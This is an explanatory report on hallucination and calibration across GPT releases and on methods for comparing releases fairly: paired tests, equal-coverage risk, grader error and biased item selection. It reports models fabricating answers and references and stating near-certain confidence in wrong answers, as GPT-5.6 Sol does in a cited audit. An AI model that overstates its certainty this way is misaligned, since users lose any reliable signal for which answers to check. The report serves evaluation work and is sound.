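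GPT-5.2 gave fewer incorrect references than GPT-5 at the start of a conversation but repeated more of them later. On the research questions, Fan and colleagues counted how many incorrect references from a model's first answer reappeared in its later ones. With thinking off, GPT-5 repeated 16 of its 299 initial incorrect references, while GPT-5.2 repeated 34 of 166. A test with only one question per conversation would measure the drop in initial errors but could not detect the increase in repetition.

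In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked 350 short questions about obscure or invented things, such as the size of a little-known painting or who wrote a nonexistent paper. In both art and research, the models declined less often and gave false answers more often when the work was real but obscure than when it was invented. This fits the earlier evidence that models are most likely to guess when they recognise a name but lack the fact. GPT-5.2 also declined considerably more often with thinking than without it, especially on obscure facts.

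## How confident the models are when they are wrong

If a model writes "a pupil of Fauré" instead of "possibly a pupil of Fauré", the reader has no reason to check. Published tests suggest that GPT models have become better at estimating how reliable their answers are, but the improvement has been uneven. On one well-known exam, GPT-5's stated confidence was further from its accuracy than o3's was. In a 2026 audit, GPT-5.6 Sol was nearly certain of most of its wrong answers.

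### Three meanings of overconfidence

"Overconfident" can describe a model that does any of these things:

- answers a question when it should have abstained
- states a false claim without hedging
- gives too high a probability that its answer is right

The guessing rate measures only how often a model fails to abstain. Hedging is harder to measure, though OpenAI came close to measuring it when it found that GPT-5.6 Sol concealed uncertainty 10% less often than GPT-5.5. Testers measure stated probabilities by asking the model for a percentage along with each answer.

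A newer model can give fewer wrong answers than an older one and still be more overconfident. Suppose an older model answers 80 of 100 questions, gives each answer a confidence of 70%, and gets 50 right. A newer one answers 60, gives each a confidence of 95%, and gets 45 right. The newer model gives 15 wrong answers instead of 30, but its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 20 percentage points, compared with 7.5 for the older model.

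### Calibration error and the Brier score

If a model is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. To measure calibration, testers usually sort answers into bins of similar stated confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of answers in each bin. The root-mean-square (RMS) version squares the gaps before averaging them, so large gaps count for more. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of mathematical proofs, gives the formula for the RMS version:

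$$\text{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{conf}_b-\text{acc}_b\bigr|\qquad\quad \text{RMS error}=\sqrt{\sum_b\frac{n_b}{n}\,(\text{conf}_b-\text{acc}_b)^2}$$

Here n is the number of answers and n_b the number in bin b. The Brier score needs no bins. It compares each stated probability, p, with the outcome, y, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\text{Brier score}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i(p_i-y_i)^2$$

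Lower is better for all three measures. Suppose a model gives ten answers, each with 90% confidence, and six are right. All ten answers fall in one bin, so both versions of the calibration error are 90 − 60 = 30 percentage points. The Brier score is (6 × 0.1² + 4 × 0.9²)/10 = 0.33. The model would have scored better, at 0.25, if it had given every answer 50% confidence.

| Stated confidence for the ten answers | Calibration error | Brier score |
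|---|---|---|
| 90% for all ten | 30 points | 0.33 |
| 60% for all ten | 0 | 0.24 |
| 90% for the six right answers, 10% for the four wrong ones | 10 points | 0.01 |

A model that states 60% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated if 60% of its answers are right, but its confidence doesn't help readers decide which answers to check. That requires good discrimination, which means giving higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

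A model can be badly calibrated and still distinguish fairly well between problems it can and can't solve. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a leading model estimated its chance of settling each of 87 open conjectures in geometry. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it settled only nine, or 10%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than if it had said 50% each time. Yet its estimates ranked the conjectures better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. It settled three of the eight conjectures it rated at 80–89%, and only two of the 42 it rated at 50–59%.

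Calibration error measures the gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy, not how often it hallucinates. OpenAI's preprint on hallucination gives two extreme examples. A model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has no calibration error, even though every answer is false. If the model is instead always right but still states 0% confidence, it never hallucinates but has the worst possible calibration error.

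### GPT-4 before and after post-training

Testers can measure a model's confidence from the percentage it states or, on a multiple-choice question, from the probabilities it assigns to A, B, C and D. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* compared these probabilities with accuracy on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The base model was highly calibrated, as the theory of pretraining predicts, but post-training made its calibration significantly worse.

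Post-training does not have to damage calibration. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, cites studies in which reinforcement learning made calibration worse. But *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) describes a model trained specifically to state its confidence accurately. The model then gave low confidence for most of its errors, and its reasoning was no less accurate. The next GPT release could therefore be better or worse calibrated than the last, depending on how its developer trains it.

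### Stated confidence and repeated answers

When OpenAI introduced SimpleQA in 2024, it tested the calibration of GPT-4o, o1-preview and their mini versions. In one test, it asked each model for its best guess and a percentage confidence. All four models were more accurate when they stated higher confidence, but they consistently overstated their chance of being right. The two larger models were better calibrated than their mini versions.

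OpenAI then asked each question 100 times and counted how often each answer came up. For every model, the more frequent answers were more likely to be right. For o1-preview, frequency roughly matched accuracy, so an answer it gave in 30 of 100 attempts was right about 30% of the time. The frequency of its answers was therefore a better guide to their reliability than the percentages it stated.

Users can apply the same idea by asking a question several times in separate conversations. If a model names three different teachers for the same composer, it is probably guessing. Matching answers are weaker evidence that the model is right, because a model that has firmly learned a false link will repeat it each time.

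### GPT models on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions from the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI. Its first paper, *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), describes how models were asked for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%, and reports their RMS calibration error. The table combines results from *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) with figures from two leaderboards, both titled *Humanity's Last Exam*. The GPT-4o and GPT-5 figures come from Scale AI's leaderboard, and those for GPT-5 Pro come from the later Scale Labs leaderboard.

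| Model | Accuracy | Average stated confidence | Calibration error | Calibration error with random confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | – | 89% | – |
| o1 | 8.0% | 93% | 83% | 45% |
| o4-mini (high) | 18.1% | 77% | 57% | 39% |
| o3 (high) | 20.3% | 55% | 34% | 36% |
| GPT-5 | 25.3% | – | 50% | – |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | – | 49% | – |

Part of the improvement in calibration since GPT-4o comes from higher accuracy. A model that always reported 100% confidence would have a calibration error of about 97% at GPT-4o's accuracy and 75% at GPT-5's.

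o3's low error is less impressive than it looks. Han and colleagues replaced each model's stated confidence with a random number from 0 to 100, and for o3 this made no significant difference. Its stated confidence was spread almost evenly across the whole range, with no strong relationship to whether an answer was right. On such a hard exam, a model can lower its calibration error just by stating lower numbers.

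o3 also stated low numbers where it should have been sure. On GSM8k, a set of simple maths problems, it answered 96.7% correctly with an average confidence of 84%, for a calibration error of 24%. o1 said 100% almost every time and had an error of only 4%. When Han and colleagues asked the models to explain their confidence as well as their answer, o3's error fell to 9%, although it did not provide the explanation. A small change in a prompt can thus matter as much as a change of model.

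On this exam, GPT-5's stated confidence matched its accuracy less closely than o3's did. Its calibration error was 16 percentage points higher, even though it answered more questions correctly and had been better at abstaining on SimpleQA. Its error was also higher than random confidence would have produced, since that baseline was 36% for o3 and falls as accuracy rises.

The exam makes models look more overconfident than they are in general. Its organisers accepted questions for review only if several leading models had failed them or, on multiple-choice questions, had done no better than chance. Even a model that is perfectly calibrated on a broad set of questions would look overconfident on questions chosen because it had failed them. As with SimpleQA, the selection may also favour later models.

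Errors in the answer key have a similar effect, because a correct answer given with high confidence can be marked wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026) corrected the exam and retested several models. The accuracy of Google's Gemini 3 Pro rose from 40% to 48%, and its calibration error fell from 56% to 49%. On the revised questions alone, its calibration error fell from 74% to 45%.

### Calibration from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6

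ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 private multiple-choice questions. Some required spatial reasoning or exact calculation. Others asked for a particular word in a well-known book, or for something a model could hardly know, such as the colour of a kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. GPT-5 had a Brier score of 0.141 at low reasoning effort, 0.117 at the standard setting and 0.121 at high effort. Random guesses with an honest 25% confidence would score 0.1875, and a human volunteer with internet access scored 0.105.

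More thinking therefore seems to help up to a point, but the test included no OpenAI model from before GPT-5. OpenAI's models also often refused the questions about words in books, mostly for copyright reasons, and ffrench-Constant and colleagues scored each refusal as a random answer with 25% confidence. A release that refused fewer of these questions could get a different score without judging its own answers any better or worse.

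*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question answering by AI agents, found that GPT-5.6 Sol stated very high confidence in almost every answer. The table shows the model's results in the audit's "clean" and "buried" conditions, with the numbers of wrong answers calculated from the published accuracy.

| Condition | Stated confidence | Answers | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
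| Clean | 90–100% | 123 | 21 |
| Buried | 90–100% | 118 | 22 |
| Buried | 80–89% | 3 | 2 |
| Buried | 60–79% | 2 | 2 |

When Sol gave answers with 90–100% confidence, its confidence averaged about 98%, but only about 82% of those answers were right. Of its 47 wrong answers, 43 came with at least 90% confidence. Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated in the clean condition and mildly overconfident in the buried condition, so near-certainty is avoidable for a model of this generation.

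The clearest comparison between GPT releases tests them on tasks rather than facts. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* includes a simulated airline customer-service job in which the model also estimates whether it has succeeded. The scores below come from the tracker's pages for GPT-5.2, GPT-5.2 at extra-high effort and GPT-5.5. Higher is better in every row.

| | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | GPT-5.5 |
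|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 67.7% | 79.5% |
| Calibration | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination (AUROC) | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.72 |

GPT-5.5 was better calibrated than GPT-5.2 at either setting. Its discrimination was much better than GPT-5.2's at the ordinary setting but slightly worse than GPT-5.2's at extra-high effort. The extra-high result comes from an earlier version of the tracker, so that small difference may mean little. Across all developers, Princeton's researchers found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models, while discrimination had stagnated and in some cases worsened. Their paper, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), points out that better calibration alone does not mean a model can tell when it is likely to fail.

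### Mixed results in medicine

Comparisons within a single subject are small, and those in medicine have conflicting results. *Comparison of GPT-5 and GPT-4o* used 120 questions from a Polish gastroenterology exam and found GPT-5 slightly more accurate and better calibrated. *Evaluation of multiple generative large language models on neurology board-style questions* found no significant relationship between stated confidence and correctness for ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-4o or ChatGPT-5. The correlation was 0.18 for ChatGPT-4 and −0.08 and −0.09 for the two newer models.

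*Assessment of the Ability of the ChatGPT-5 Model* reports that ChatGPT-5's stated confidence on an endocrinology exam was significantly higher for its 91 right answers than for its 28 wrong ones. The reported test statistic corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.63, which means that confidence did help separate right answers from wrong ones, but only weakly. These studies used about a hundred questions per exam, too few to establish whether GPT-5's confidence is a better guide to correctness in one speciality than in another.

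### Whether rarer errors do more harm

A more truthful model could in principle leave its users with more false beliefs. The system card in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* lists over-reliance among GPT-4's risks. The concern is that people come to trust a model as it grows more truthful, and then check its answers less. If checking always finds an error, the number of undetected errors is the number of errors multiplied by the share of claims left unchecked:

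| Invented example | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| False claims per 1,000 | 100 | 50 |
| Share of claims left unchecked | 20% | 60% |
| Undetected false claims | 20 | 30 |

Errors halve but the unchecked share triples, so the number of undetected errors rises by half.

Halving a model's errors can leave users worse off only if they more than double the share of claims they leave unchecked. Someone who already leaves half unchecked cannot do that. The people at risk are careful users, such as a lawyer who used to look up every citation and now looks up a few.

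The argument is also weaker when checks often fail, because preventing errors then matters more than checking for them. Suppose a check exposes a false claim only 60% of the time, which is plausible for invented relations that no source explicitly denies. The older model's user then misses 52 false claims (20 unchecked and 32 missed by checks), while the newer model's user misses 38 (30 unchecked and 8 missed by checks).

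The size of the effect depends on how much people reduce their checking, and the tripling above is only an assumption. The growing number of court filings with fabricated citations fits the argument, but wider use of AI would also explain it. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* warns that surgical trainees who trust GPT-5's explanations uncritically could absorb false claims, but it tested only the model. Researchers could measure the effect directly by giving one group a more accurate model and a similar group a less accurate one, planting the same false claims in both sets of answers, and counting how many each group caught.

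Stated confidence was little help in choosing which of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers to check in the 2026 audit. The model gave a confidence below 90% for only five of its 246 answers. Four of those five were wrong, so low confidence was a good warning sign, but the other 43 wrong answers came with confidence of 90% or more. OpenAI's preprint adds that some users disregard such warnings, so it may be better for a model to withhold a doubtful answer.

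Misplaced trust would do the most damage in a subject where the newer model has become worse. People can judge a model most easily on subjects they know, and may then rely on it for subjects they don't. Suppose errors in a specialised field rise from 30 to 45 per 100 answers, while good results elsewhere lead a user to leave 60% of answers unchecked instead of 20%. If every check finds the error, undetected errors in that field rise from 6 to 27 per 100 answers, even though the model's average error rate across all subjects may have fallen.

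## How to compare two releases fairly

To find out whether a new release is worse in one subject, a tester has to give both models the same questions under the same conditions, and ask enough of them in that subject to tell a real change from chance. Most published comparisons fail on at least one of these points. A full test has eight steps:

1. Choose the domains, the number of items in each and the method of analysis before either model answers anything.
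2. Fix the exact model versions, reasoning effort, tools, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and answer length.
3. Write three kinds of relation item: true relations, false relations between real things, and questions about invented things.
4. Run both models on the same items during the same few days, and run the older model twice.
5. Remove the models' names, shuffle the answers, grade them, and check a sample of the grades by hand.
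6. Compare the models' errors when they answer the same share of the questions.
7. Compare the results item by item, and correct for the number of domains.
8. Retest any domain that looks worse, using new items.

### Settings and domains

The exact version matters because a developer can update a model without changing its name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) cites a study that tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

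Reasoning effort can hide a change between releases. Kaplan trained a small reasoning model on medical advice, varying the share that was subtly harmful. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice until 90% of the training advice was harmful. With reasoning off, they got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. His experiment was about harmful behaviour, but hallucination rates also varied with effort on HalluHard's legal questions. A fair test should therefore include the default setting and the lowest one that people commonly use. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card similarly plots results across several levels of effort.

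Answer length can change which model scores higher. On HealthBench, GPT-5.1 scored 64.2 and GPT-5 scored 63.1, but after OpenAI deducted about three points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, GPT-5.1 fell to 50.9 and GPT-5 to 57.7. In a relation test, the simplest way to control for length is to ask both models for the same number of relations.

The domains need to be narrow and chosen in advance. "Music" is too broad to reveal a problem with questions about the pupils of minor composers, and a tester who picks the domain after seeing the results will tend to pick one that looks bad by chance. Kaplan dealt with this by testing in two stages. A preliminary run over seven kinds of behaviour showed the clearest shifts in two of them, while the overall score did not change. He then wrote new questions for those two and reported only the new results.

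### Three kinds of relation item

| Kind of item | Example | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| True relation | Did Gabriel Fauré teach Maurice Ravel? | Yes |
| False relation between real people | Did Gabriel Fauré teach Claude Debussy? | No |
| Question about an invented person | Who taught the composer Aurélien Vastrade? | I don't know of him |

A test needs all three because a model can do well on any one of them without being reliable. A model that answers yes to every question gets every true relation right, and one that declines every question never accepts an invented name. For example, GPT-4.1 confirmed more of the real Hitler references in film scenes than GPT-4o did, but also more of the false ones.

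False relations should be plausible. One way to write them is to swap partners between true pairs from the same profession, city and period, so that a model can't rule them out from dates alone. Each false relation then needs checking against a complete list of true ones, so relations such as friendship, which have no such list, are unsuitable for this part of the test.

Testers should also vary the wording. "Did Fauré teach Debussy?" is neutral, whereas "When did Debussy begin his lessons with Fauré?" assumes that the lessons took place. Models may handle the two very differently, so testers should report the results separately. A third format asks the model for five relations of its own choice, which measures what it invents when the prompt suggests none.

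### Questions about invented things

If a question asks about a person, paper or drug that does not exist, any specific answer is a fabrication, so the grader needs no answer key and does not have to judge whether an unrecorded fact might be true. The tester can also write new questions whenever the old ones become public.

RIKER, a test by the company Kamiwaza AI, applies this idea to supplied documents. A program creates a database of invented people, properties and companies, then uses it to fill in templates for leases, sales reports and staff evaluations (Roig, 2025, *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*). The tested model receives these documents and answers questions about them. Some questions name people or companies that appear nowhere in the documents. Others ask for a detail that one of the documents lacks, such as the pet deposit in a lease with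 no pet clause.

When given documents totalling about 128,000 tokens (words or parts of words), DeepSeek-V3 correctly answered 88.3% of the questions about single documents. But it fabricated answers to 30.4% of the questions about nonexistent entities and missing details. A test that asked only about information in the documents would have missed this weakness. The 30.4% is imprecise because it comes from roughly 30 of the 301 questions, each asked eight times.

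The successor study, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026), used more questions and 35 open-weight models, none of them a GPT model. It again found that models that read documents about equally well can fabricate at very different rates. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B scored 91% and 90% on reading, but their fabrication rates were 3.4% and 49.5%.

The study also includes three successive releases from the GLM family. The fabrication rates below are each model's lowest at any temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. The reading scores come from the temperature with the best overall accuracy.

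| | GLM 4.5 | GLM 4.6 | GLM 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reading, 32,000 tokens | 97.7% | 94.1% | 95.3% |
| Fabrication, 32,000 tokens | 1.2% | 7.0% | 16.3% |
| Fabrication, 128,000 tokens | 3.2% | 13.8% | 10.4% |
| Fabrication, 200,000 tokens | – | 69.5% | 46.7% |

GLM 4.7 read the shortest documents slightly better than GLM 4.6 but fabricated more than twice as often. With longer documents, it fabricated less than GLM 4.6. A developer could truthfully report an improvement or a decline, depending on the document length it tested.

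Two of Meta's models also ranked differently in the studies. Llama 3.3 70B fabricated more often than Llama 3.1 70B in an expanded test from the first study (45.0% against 38.8%), but less often in the larger study (41.7% against 49.5% with the shortest documents). A gap of six to eight points between two releases may therefore reverse when the questions or settings change. The software that runs a model may also matter. DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated 14.4% of the time on one type of hardware and 6.4% on another, and Roig suspects that different software versions were responsible.

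RIKER's database lists everyone in its documents, so it is easy to confirm that an invented person isn't in them. In a closed-book test, an invented name might belong to a real person. *The Drill-Down and Fabricate Test (DDFT)* (2025) describes a way to reduce this risk. Its items include fictional experts, such as "Professor Eleanor Vance of the Zurich Institute for Theoretical Biology", and false claims and made-up technical terms for each domain. GPT-5.1 wrote the items, and people checked each one by hand and on Google Scholar. For comparing GPT releases, templates would be a safer source of names than a GPT model, since a model may treat names from its own family as more or less plausible than others.

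Invented names such as Aurélien Vastrade are a seriously limited test, because models seem to guess most readily when they recognise a name but lack the fact. A model could score perfectly on invented people and still often make false links between real composers. Attaching an invented work to a real person partly solves this, for example by asking who conducted the premiere of a made-up opera by Ravel. The name is familiar, but any specific answer is still false.

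### Separating knowledge from willingness to answer

A model that makes more errors may know less, or it may just answer more often. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), two open models each answered 38.8% of the questions correctly, but the one that abstained far more often hallucinated on 30.0% of them and the other on 58.7%.

*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) compares models at the same coverage, the share of questions answered. It defines risk as the share of those answers that are wrong, or 1 minus precision. In its example, one model answers 5% of questions with 99% precision, and another answers 80% with 90% precision. The first hallucinates on 0.05% of all questions and the second on 8%. But the second might also reach 99% precision if it gave only its most confident 5% of answers, so these scores don't show which model is better at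 abstaining when it would be wrong.

To make the comparison, a tester ranks each model's answers by confidence and withholds the least confident ones first. Plotting the risk at each level of coverage gives a curve for each model. In this invented example, the newer model answers more questions and gets a larger share of them wrong:

| 1,000 questions | Older model | Newer model | Newer model, 600 most confident answers |
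|---|---|---|---|
| Answered | 600 | 800 | 600 |
| Wrong | 150 | 240 | 120 |
| Risk | 25% | 30% | 20% |

When both models answer the same share of questions, the newer one is more reliable, so its extra errors come from answering more questions. If 180 of its 600 most confident answers had been wrong, its error rate on them would have been 30%, and answering more questions could not fully explain the extra errors.

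At equal coverage, a lower risk can come from better answers or from a better choice of which ones to withhold. Suppose a model would get 50 of 100 questions wrong if it answered them all. It withholds 40 answers, of which 32 would have been wrong, so 18 of the remaining 60 are wrong, a risk of 30%. If 36 of the 40 withheld answers would have been wrong, the risk would be 23%. If the model instead withheld the same 40 but had learned enough to correct six of the 18 wrong answers, the risk would be 20%.

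Zhang and colleagues measured both effects in three open models on three sets of factual questions. They compared TruthRL, which trains a model to abstain, with separate confidence checks on the original model. On average, the original model would have wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions that the trained model declined and 84.6% of those that the strongest confidence check declined. The trained model's remaining advantage came from giving more correct answers. A release that abstains more and makes fewer errors may therefore also be giving more correct answers.

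Published results rarely allow this comparison. *HalluLens* (2025) tested two Llama releases of the same size on short questions from Wikipedia. Llama 3.1 70B declined to answer 52% of the questions, and Llama 3.3 70B declined 20%. Correct answers rose from 30% to 40% of all questions, but the share of attempted answers that were wrong also rose, from 37% to 50%. About seven in ten of the extra answers were wrong. Without a confidence score for each answer, we can't tell how the newer model would have done if it had answered only 48% of the questions, as the older one did.

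The method needs a good way to rank answers. Stated confidence would hardly work for GPT-5.6 Sol, which stated at least 90% confidence in nearly every answer in the 2026 audit. Asking each question ten times and counting how often the same answer recurs takes more queries but is probably better, given OpenAI's earlier results with repeated answers. Changing the prompt to make a model answer more or less often is also unreliable, since Zhang and colleagues cite work in which models trained to abstain responded poorly to such instructions. As a further check, the tester can compare both models at 100% coverage by telling them to answer every question.

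### A paired test with 400 items

Suppose both releases answer the same 400 questions in one domain:

| | Newer model right | Newer model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Older model right | 230 | 50 |
| Older model wrong | 30 | 90 |

The error rate rises from 30% (120 of 400) to 35% (140 of 400). McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the 80 items on which the models differ. If the releases were equally good, each of the 80 would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. With *b* items that become wrong and *c* that become right:

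$$z=\frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}=\frac{50-30}{\sqrt{80}}\approx 2.24$$

This corresponds to a p-value of about 0.025, so chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in 40. By the usual threshold of 0.05, the newer model is significantly worse.

Pairing the items makes a large difference because both models get many of the same questions right or wrong, and pairing removes that shared variation. Treating the two error rates as if they came from separate sets of questions would give z ≈ 1.51 and p = 0.13, which is not significant. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) applied a one-sided version of the paired test to compressed copies of open models. With about 20,000 questions, they could detect a drop in accuracy as small as 0.3 percentage points.

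But the result from 400 items is no longer significant after correcting for testing 20 domains. Even if no domain had changed, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one had a p-value of 0.025 or lower. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 0.05 threshold by the number of tests, so each domain needs a p-value below 0.0025. With 80 changed items, at least 54 would have to change from right to wrong to meet that threshold.

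Kübler and colleagues propose another method for cases where only one task or domain among many may have become worse. It takes the largest standardised drop and uses simulation to estimate how often chance alone would produce a drop at least that large in any of them. With 20 domains of similar size, this would happen in roughly a quarter of simulations for a largest drop of z = 2.24. Pooling all the items into one test is more sensitive when every domain gets slightly worse, but it can easily miss a drop in a single domain.

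A change can be real even if it isn't statistically significant after the correction. The estimated rise in this domain is 5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6 to 9.4 points. Widened to allow for 20 domains, the interval runs from a fall of 1.7 points to a rise of 11.7. The test therefore cannot exclude a serious regression, and the domain is worth testing again with new items.

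### How many items, and how many runs

Suppose a fifth of the items change result between releases, as in the example, and the true rise in errors is 5 points. An 80% chance of detecting that rise in a single planned domain requires about 630 items. Testing 20 domains, with the correction, requires about 1,190 items in each, or nearly 24,000 in total.

Testing in two stages would need about half as many items. The first stage could use 400 items per domain and flag every domain where z is above 1. This would catch about 89% of 5-point rises, but would also flag about three unchanged domains by chance. The second stage would use about 900 new items in each of the four flagged domains, for a total of about 11,600 items across both stages. The risk of missing a real regression would be about 29% instead of 20%.

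Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a general formula for the number of questions:

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,\bigl(\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K_A+\sigma_B^2/K_B\bigr)}{\delta^2}$$

Here δ is the difference to detect, and the two z values set the risks of a false alarm and of a missed change. ω² measures how much the gap between the models varies from question to question. The σ² terms measure how much each model's answers to the same question vary at random, and K is the number of times each model answers each question. With plausible values and no random variation in the answers, detecting a 3-point difference takes about 969 questions.

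Repeated runs reduce only the random variation in answers. In another of Miller's examples, a 198-question test can detect a difference of about 13.2 points if each model answers each question once, and 7.5 points if each answers ten times. By the same formula, asking ten times as many questions once each would lower the figure to about 4.2 points with the same number of answers. New questions therefore help more than repeats, but repeats may be the only option in a narrow subject where usable facts run out.

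Related questions add less information than the same number of unrelated ones. Ten questions about Fauré's pupils depend on the same body of knowledge, so a tester should treat them as a group when calculating the margin of error. Miller found that doing this made the margin of error on one reading test about three times as wide. A tester should also group RIKER's eight runs of each question, because they are not eight independent questions.

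Running the older model twice shows how much results vary when the model stays the same. Kübler and colleagues found that rerunning a model, or moving it to different hardware or software, flipped 1.3% to 2.8% of its scores. That would be 5 to 11 items in 400, well below the 80 in the example. The figure could be higher for GPT models, whose answers also vary through random sampling. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software tool for such comparisons, warns that two runs of one model can differ by more than the reported gap between two models.

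Rewording questions can help show whether the newer model has lost a fact or only fails to produce it for one phrasing. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, rephrase each question and treat the knowledge as accessible if any version gets the right answer. Their labels became fairly stable at about ten rewordings. But a single success is too weak a standard for questions about relations, such as who taught whom. A model that guesses at random among five plausible teachers has an 89% chance of naming the right one at least once in ten attempts, so the share of rewordings answered correctly is a better measure.

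### Graders that make mistakes

Most large tests use a language model as the grader. Hiding the names of the tested models prevents the grader from favouring one by name, though it may still favour a familiar style. Kaplan argues that the grader's errors largely cancel in a comparison, provided they are the same for both models and the grader can detect at least some of the change between them.

The errors cancel only in part. If a grader catches a share *s* of the false answers and wrongly flags a share *f* of the true ones, a true error rate *e* appears as

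$$m=s\,e+f\,(1-e)$$

If a grader flags a share *s* of false answers and a share *f* of true ones, and both rates are the same for two models, the measured gap between the models is the real gap multiplied by *s* − *f*. Suppose the grader wrongly flags 5% of true answers in every domain, and catches 90% of false answers about drugs but only 40% of those about minor composers. A real rise of 5 points would appear as 4.25 points for drugs and 1.75 for composers, so the same regression would be much harder to detect in music.

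The result can even reverse if the newer model's false answers are harder to recognise. Suppose the real error rate rises from 10% to 15%, and the grader wrongly marks 5% of each model's correct answers as false. If it catches 80% of the older model's false answers but only 50% of the newer one's, the measured error rate falls from 12.5% to 11.75%, and the newer model appears more accurate although it is less so.

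Testers can address this problem by checking grades by hand for each domain and each model separately. *HalluLens* reports that its grader judged correctness with 95.6% accuracy overall, but a grader can be less accurate in some domains. In the 400-item example, people should check all 80 items on which the models differ, since these determine the result. They should also check a random sample of the rest, because the grader may have missed false answers from one model or both. With estimates of *s* and *f*, the tester can calculate the real rate as (*m* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*).

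### Test items that favour the newer model

A test made from an older model's failures, such as OpenAI's flagged conversations, can be heavily biased. Suppose two equally good models each get 200 of 1,000 questions wrong. Each model has 100 questions it always gets wrong, and it misses another 100 by chance, which differ from run to run. The two models' errors are unrelated. A tester then keeps only the 200 questions the older model got wrong.

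| Wrong answers on the 200 selected questions | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Older model, first run | 200 | 100% |
| Older model, run again | about 111 | 56% |
| Newer model | about 40 | 20% |

Running the older model again corrects for its chance errors but not for its consistent weaknesses. The newer model appears to have cut errors by almost two-thirds, even though it is no better. Real models share many weaknesses, which would make this bias smaller.

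The best remedy is to choose questions without looking at any model's answers, for example by sampling at random from a catalogue. If a test must focus on difficult questions, it can include equal numbers that each model got wrong, and both models should then answer them again. Once the newer model is released, users' complaints could supply the questions it got wrong.

Dropping questions that rarely change, as Kübler and colleagues recommend, works well for testing compressed models but could make a comparison of releases worse. They removed 5,604 questions that a model had always or never solved in ten slightly randomised runs. This nearly halved the test, but it also lost 14% of the questions on which a heavily compressed version gave a different result. Two separate releases probably differ in more ways than a model and its compressed version. New regressions would appear on questions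 that the older model always gets right, so those questions should stay in the test.

Leaked questions also tend to favour newer models, because published questions have had more time to enter their training data. One remedy is to write new questions for each test. *HalluLens* generates 5,000 each time, and its results varied by about one percentage point over three runs. RIKER's scores for the two best models it retested varied by 1.5 points across four sets of documents, the original and three new sets. New questions about obscure real relations are harder to produce, so a tester may have to keep some private. If a release improves on the public questions but not on equally difficult private ones, a leak is a likely explanation.

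### Retired models and the weight of each domain

Testers should save a model's full answers, prompts and settings before OpenAI retires it, because they can't run a paired test or apply a new grader with scores alone. They can still compare the saved answers with those of later releases, though the questions may leak in the meantime. OpenAI is about to remove GPT-5 and o3 from its API, so testers have very little time left to save those models' answers.

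Combining the domains into one score requires weights. Weighting by use answers the question of how many false statements people will see, but a false drug interaction can do much more damage than a false music teacher. In this invented example, the choice of weights decides which model is better:

| | Share of questions | Harm per false answer | Older model's error rate | Newer model's error rate |
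|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common subjects | 90% | 1 | 10% | 6% |
| Music history | 8% | 1 | 30% | 40% |
| Drug interactions | 2% | 50 | 5% | 9% |

The error rate falls from 11.5% to 8.8% when weighted by use, but the total per 100 questions rises from 16.4 to 17.6 when weighted by harm. The newer model is better overall only if a false drug interaction does less than 35 times as much harm as an ordinary error. The relative harm is a judgment, and a pharmacist and a music historian would judge it differently. Reporting separate error rates for each domain, rather than a single combined score, lets them apply their own weights.

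### What a developer should publish

Miller recommends reporting the number of questions, the number of groups of related questions, the margin of error, and the paired difference between models. *MuninAI* (2026) provides a useful model for abstention, because it reports the share of questions answered separately for answerable questions and for fabricated references, where declining is correct. For each new GPT release, the minimum would be:

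- the exact versions, dates, reasoning effort, tools and system prompts for the new model and its predecessor, with average answer lengths
- the source of the test items, including how many came from either model's failures
- correct, wrong and abstained answers for both models in each domain, on the same items
- the number of items that became wrong and the number that became right
- the risk of both models at equal coverage
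- separate results for true relations, false relations between real things, and invented things
- the identity of the grader, and its error rates in each domain when people checked it
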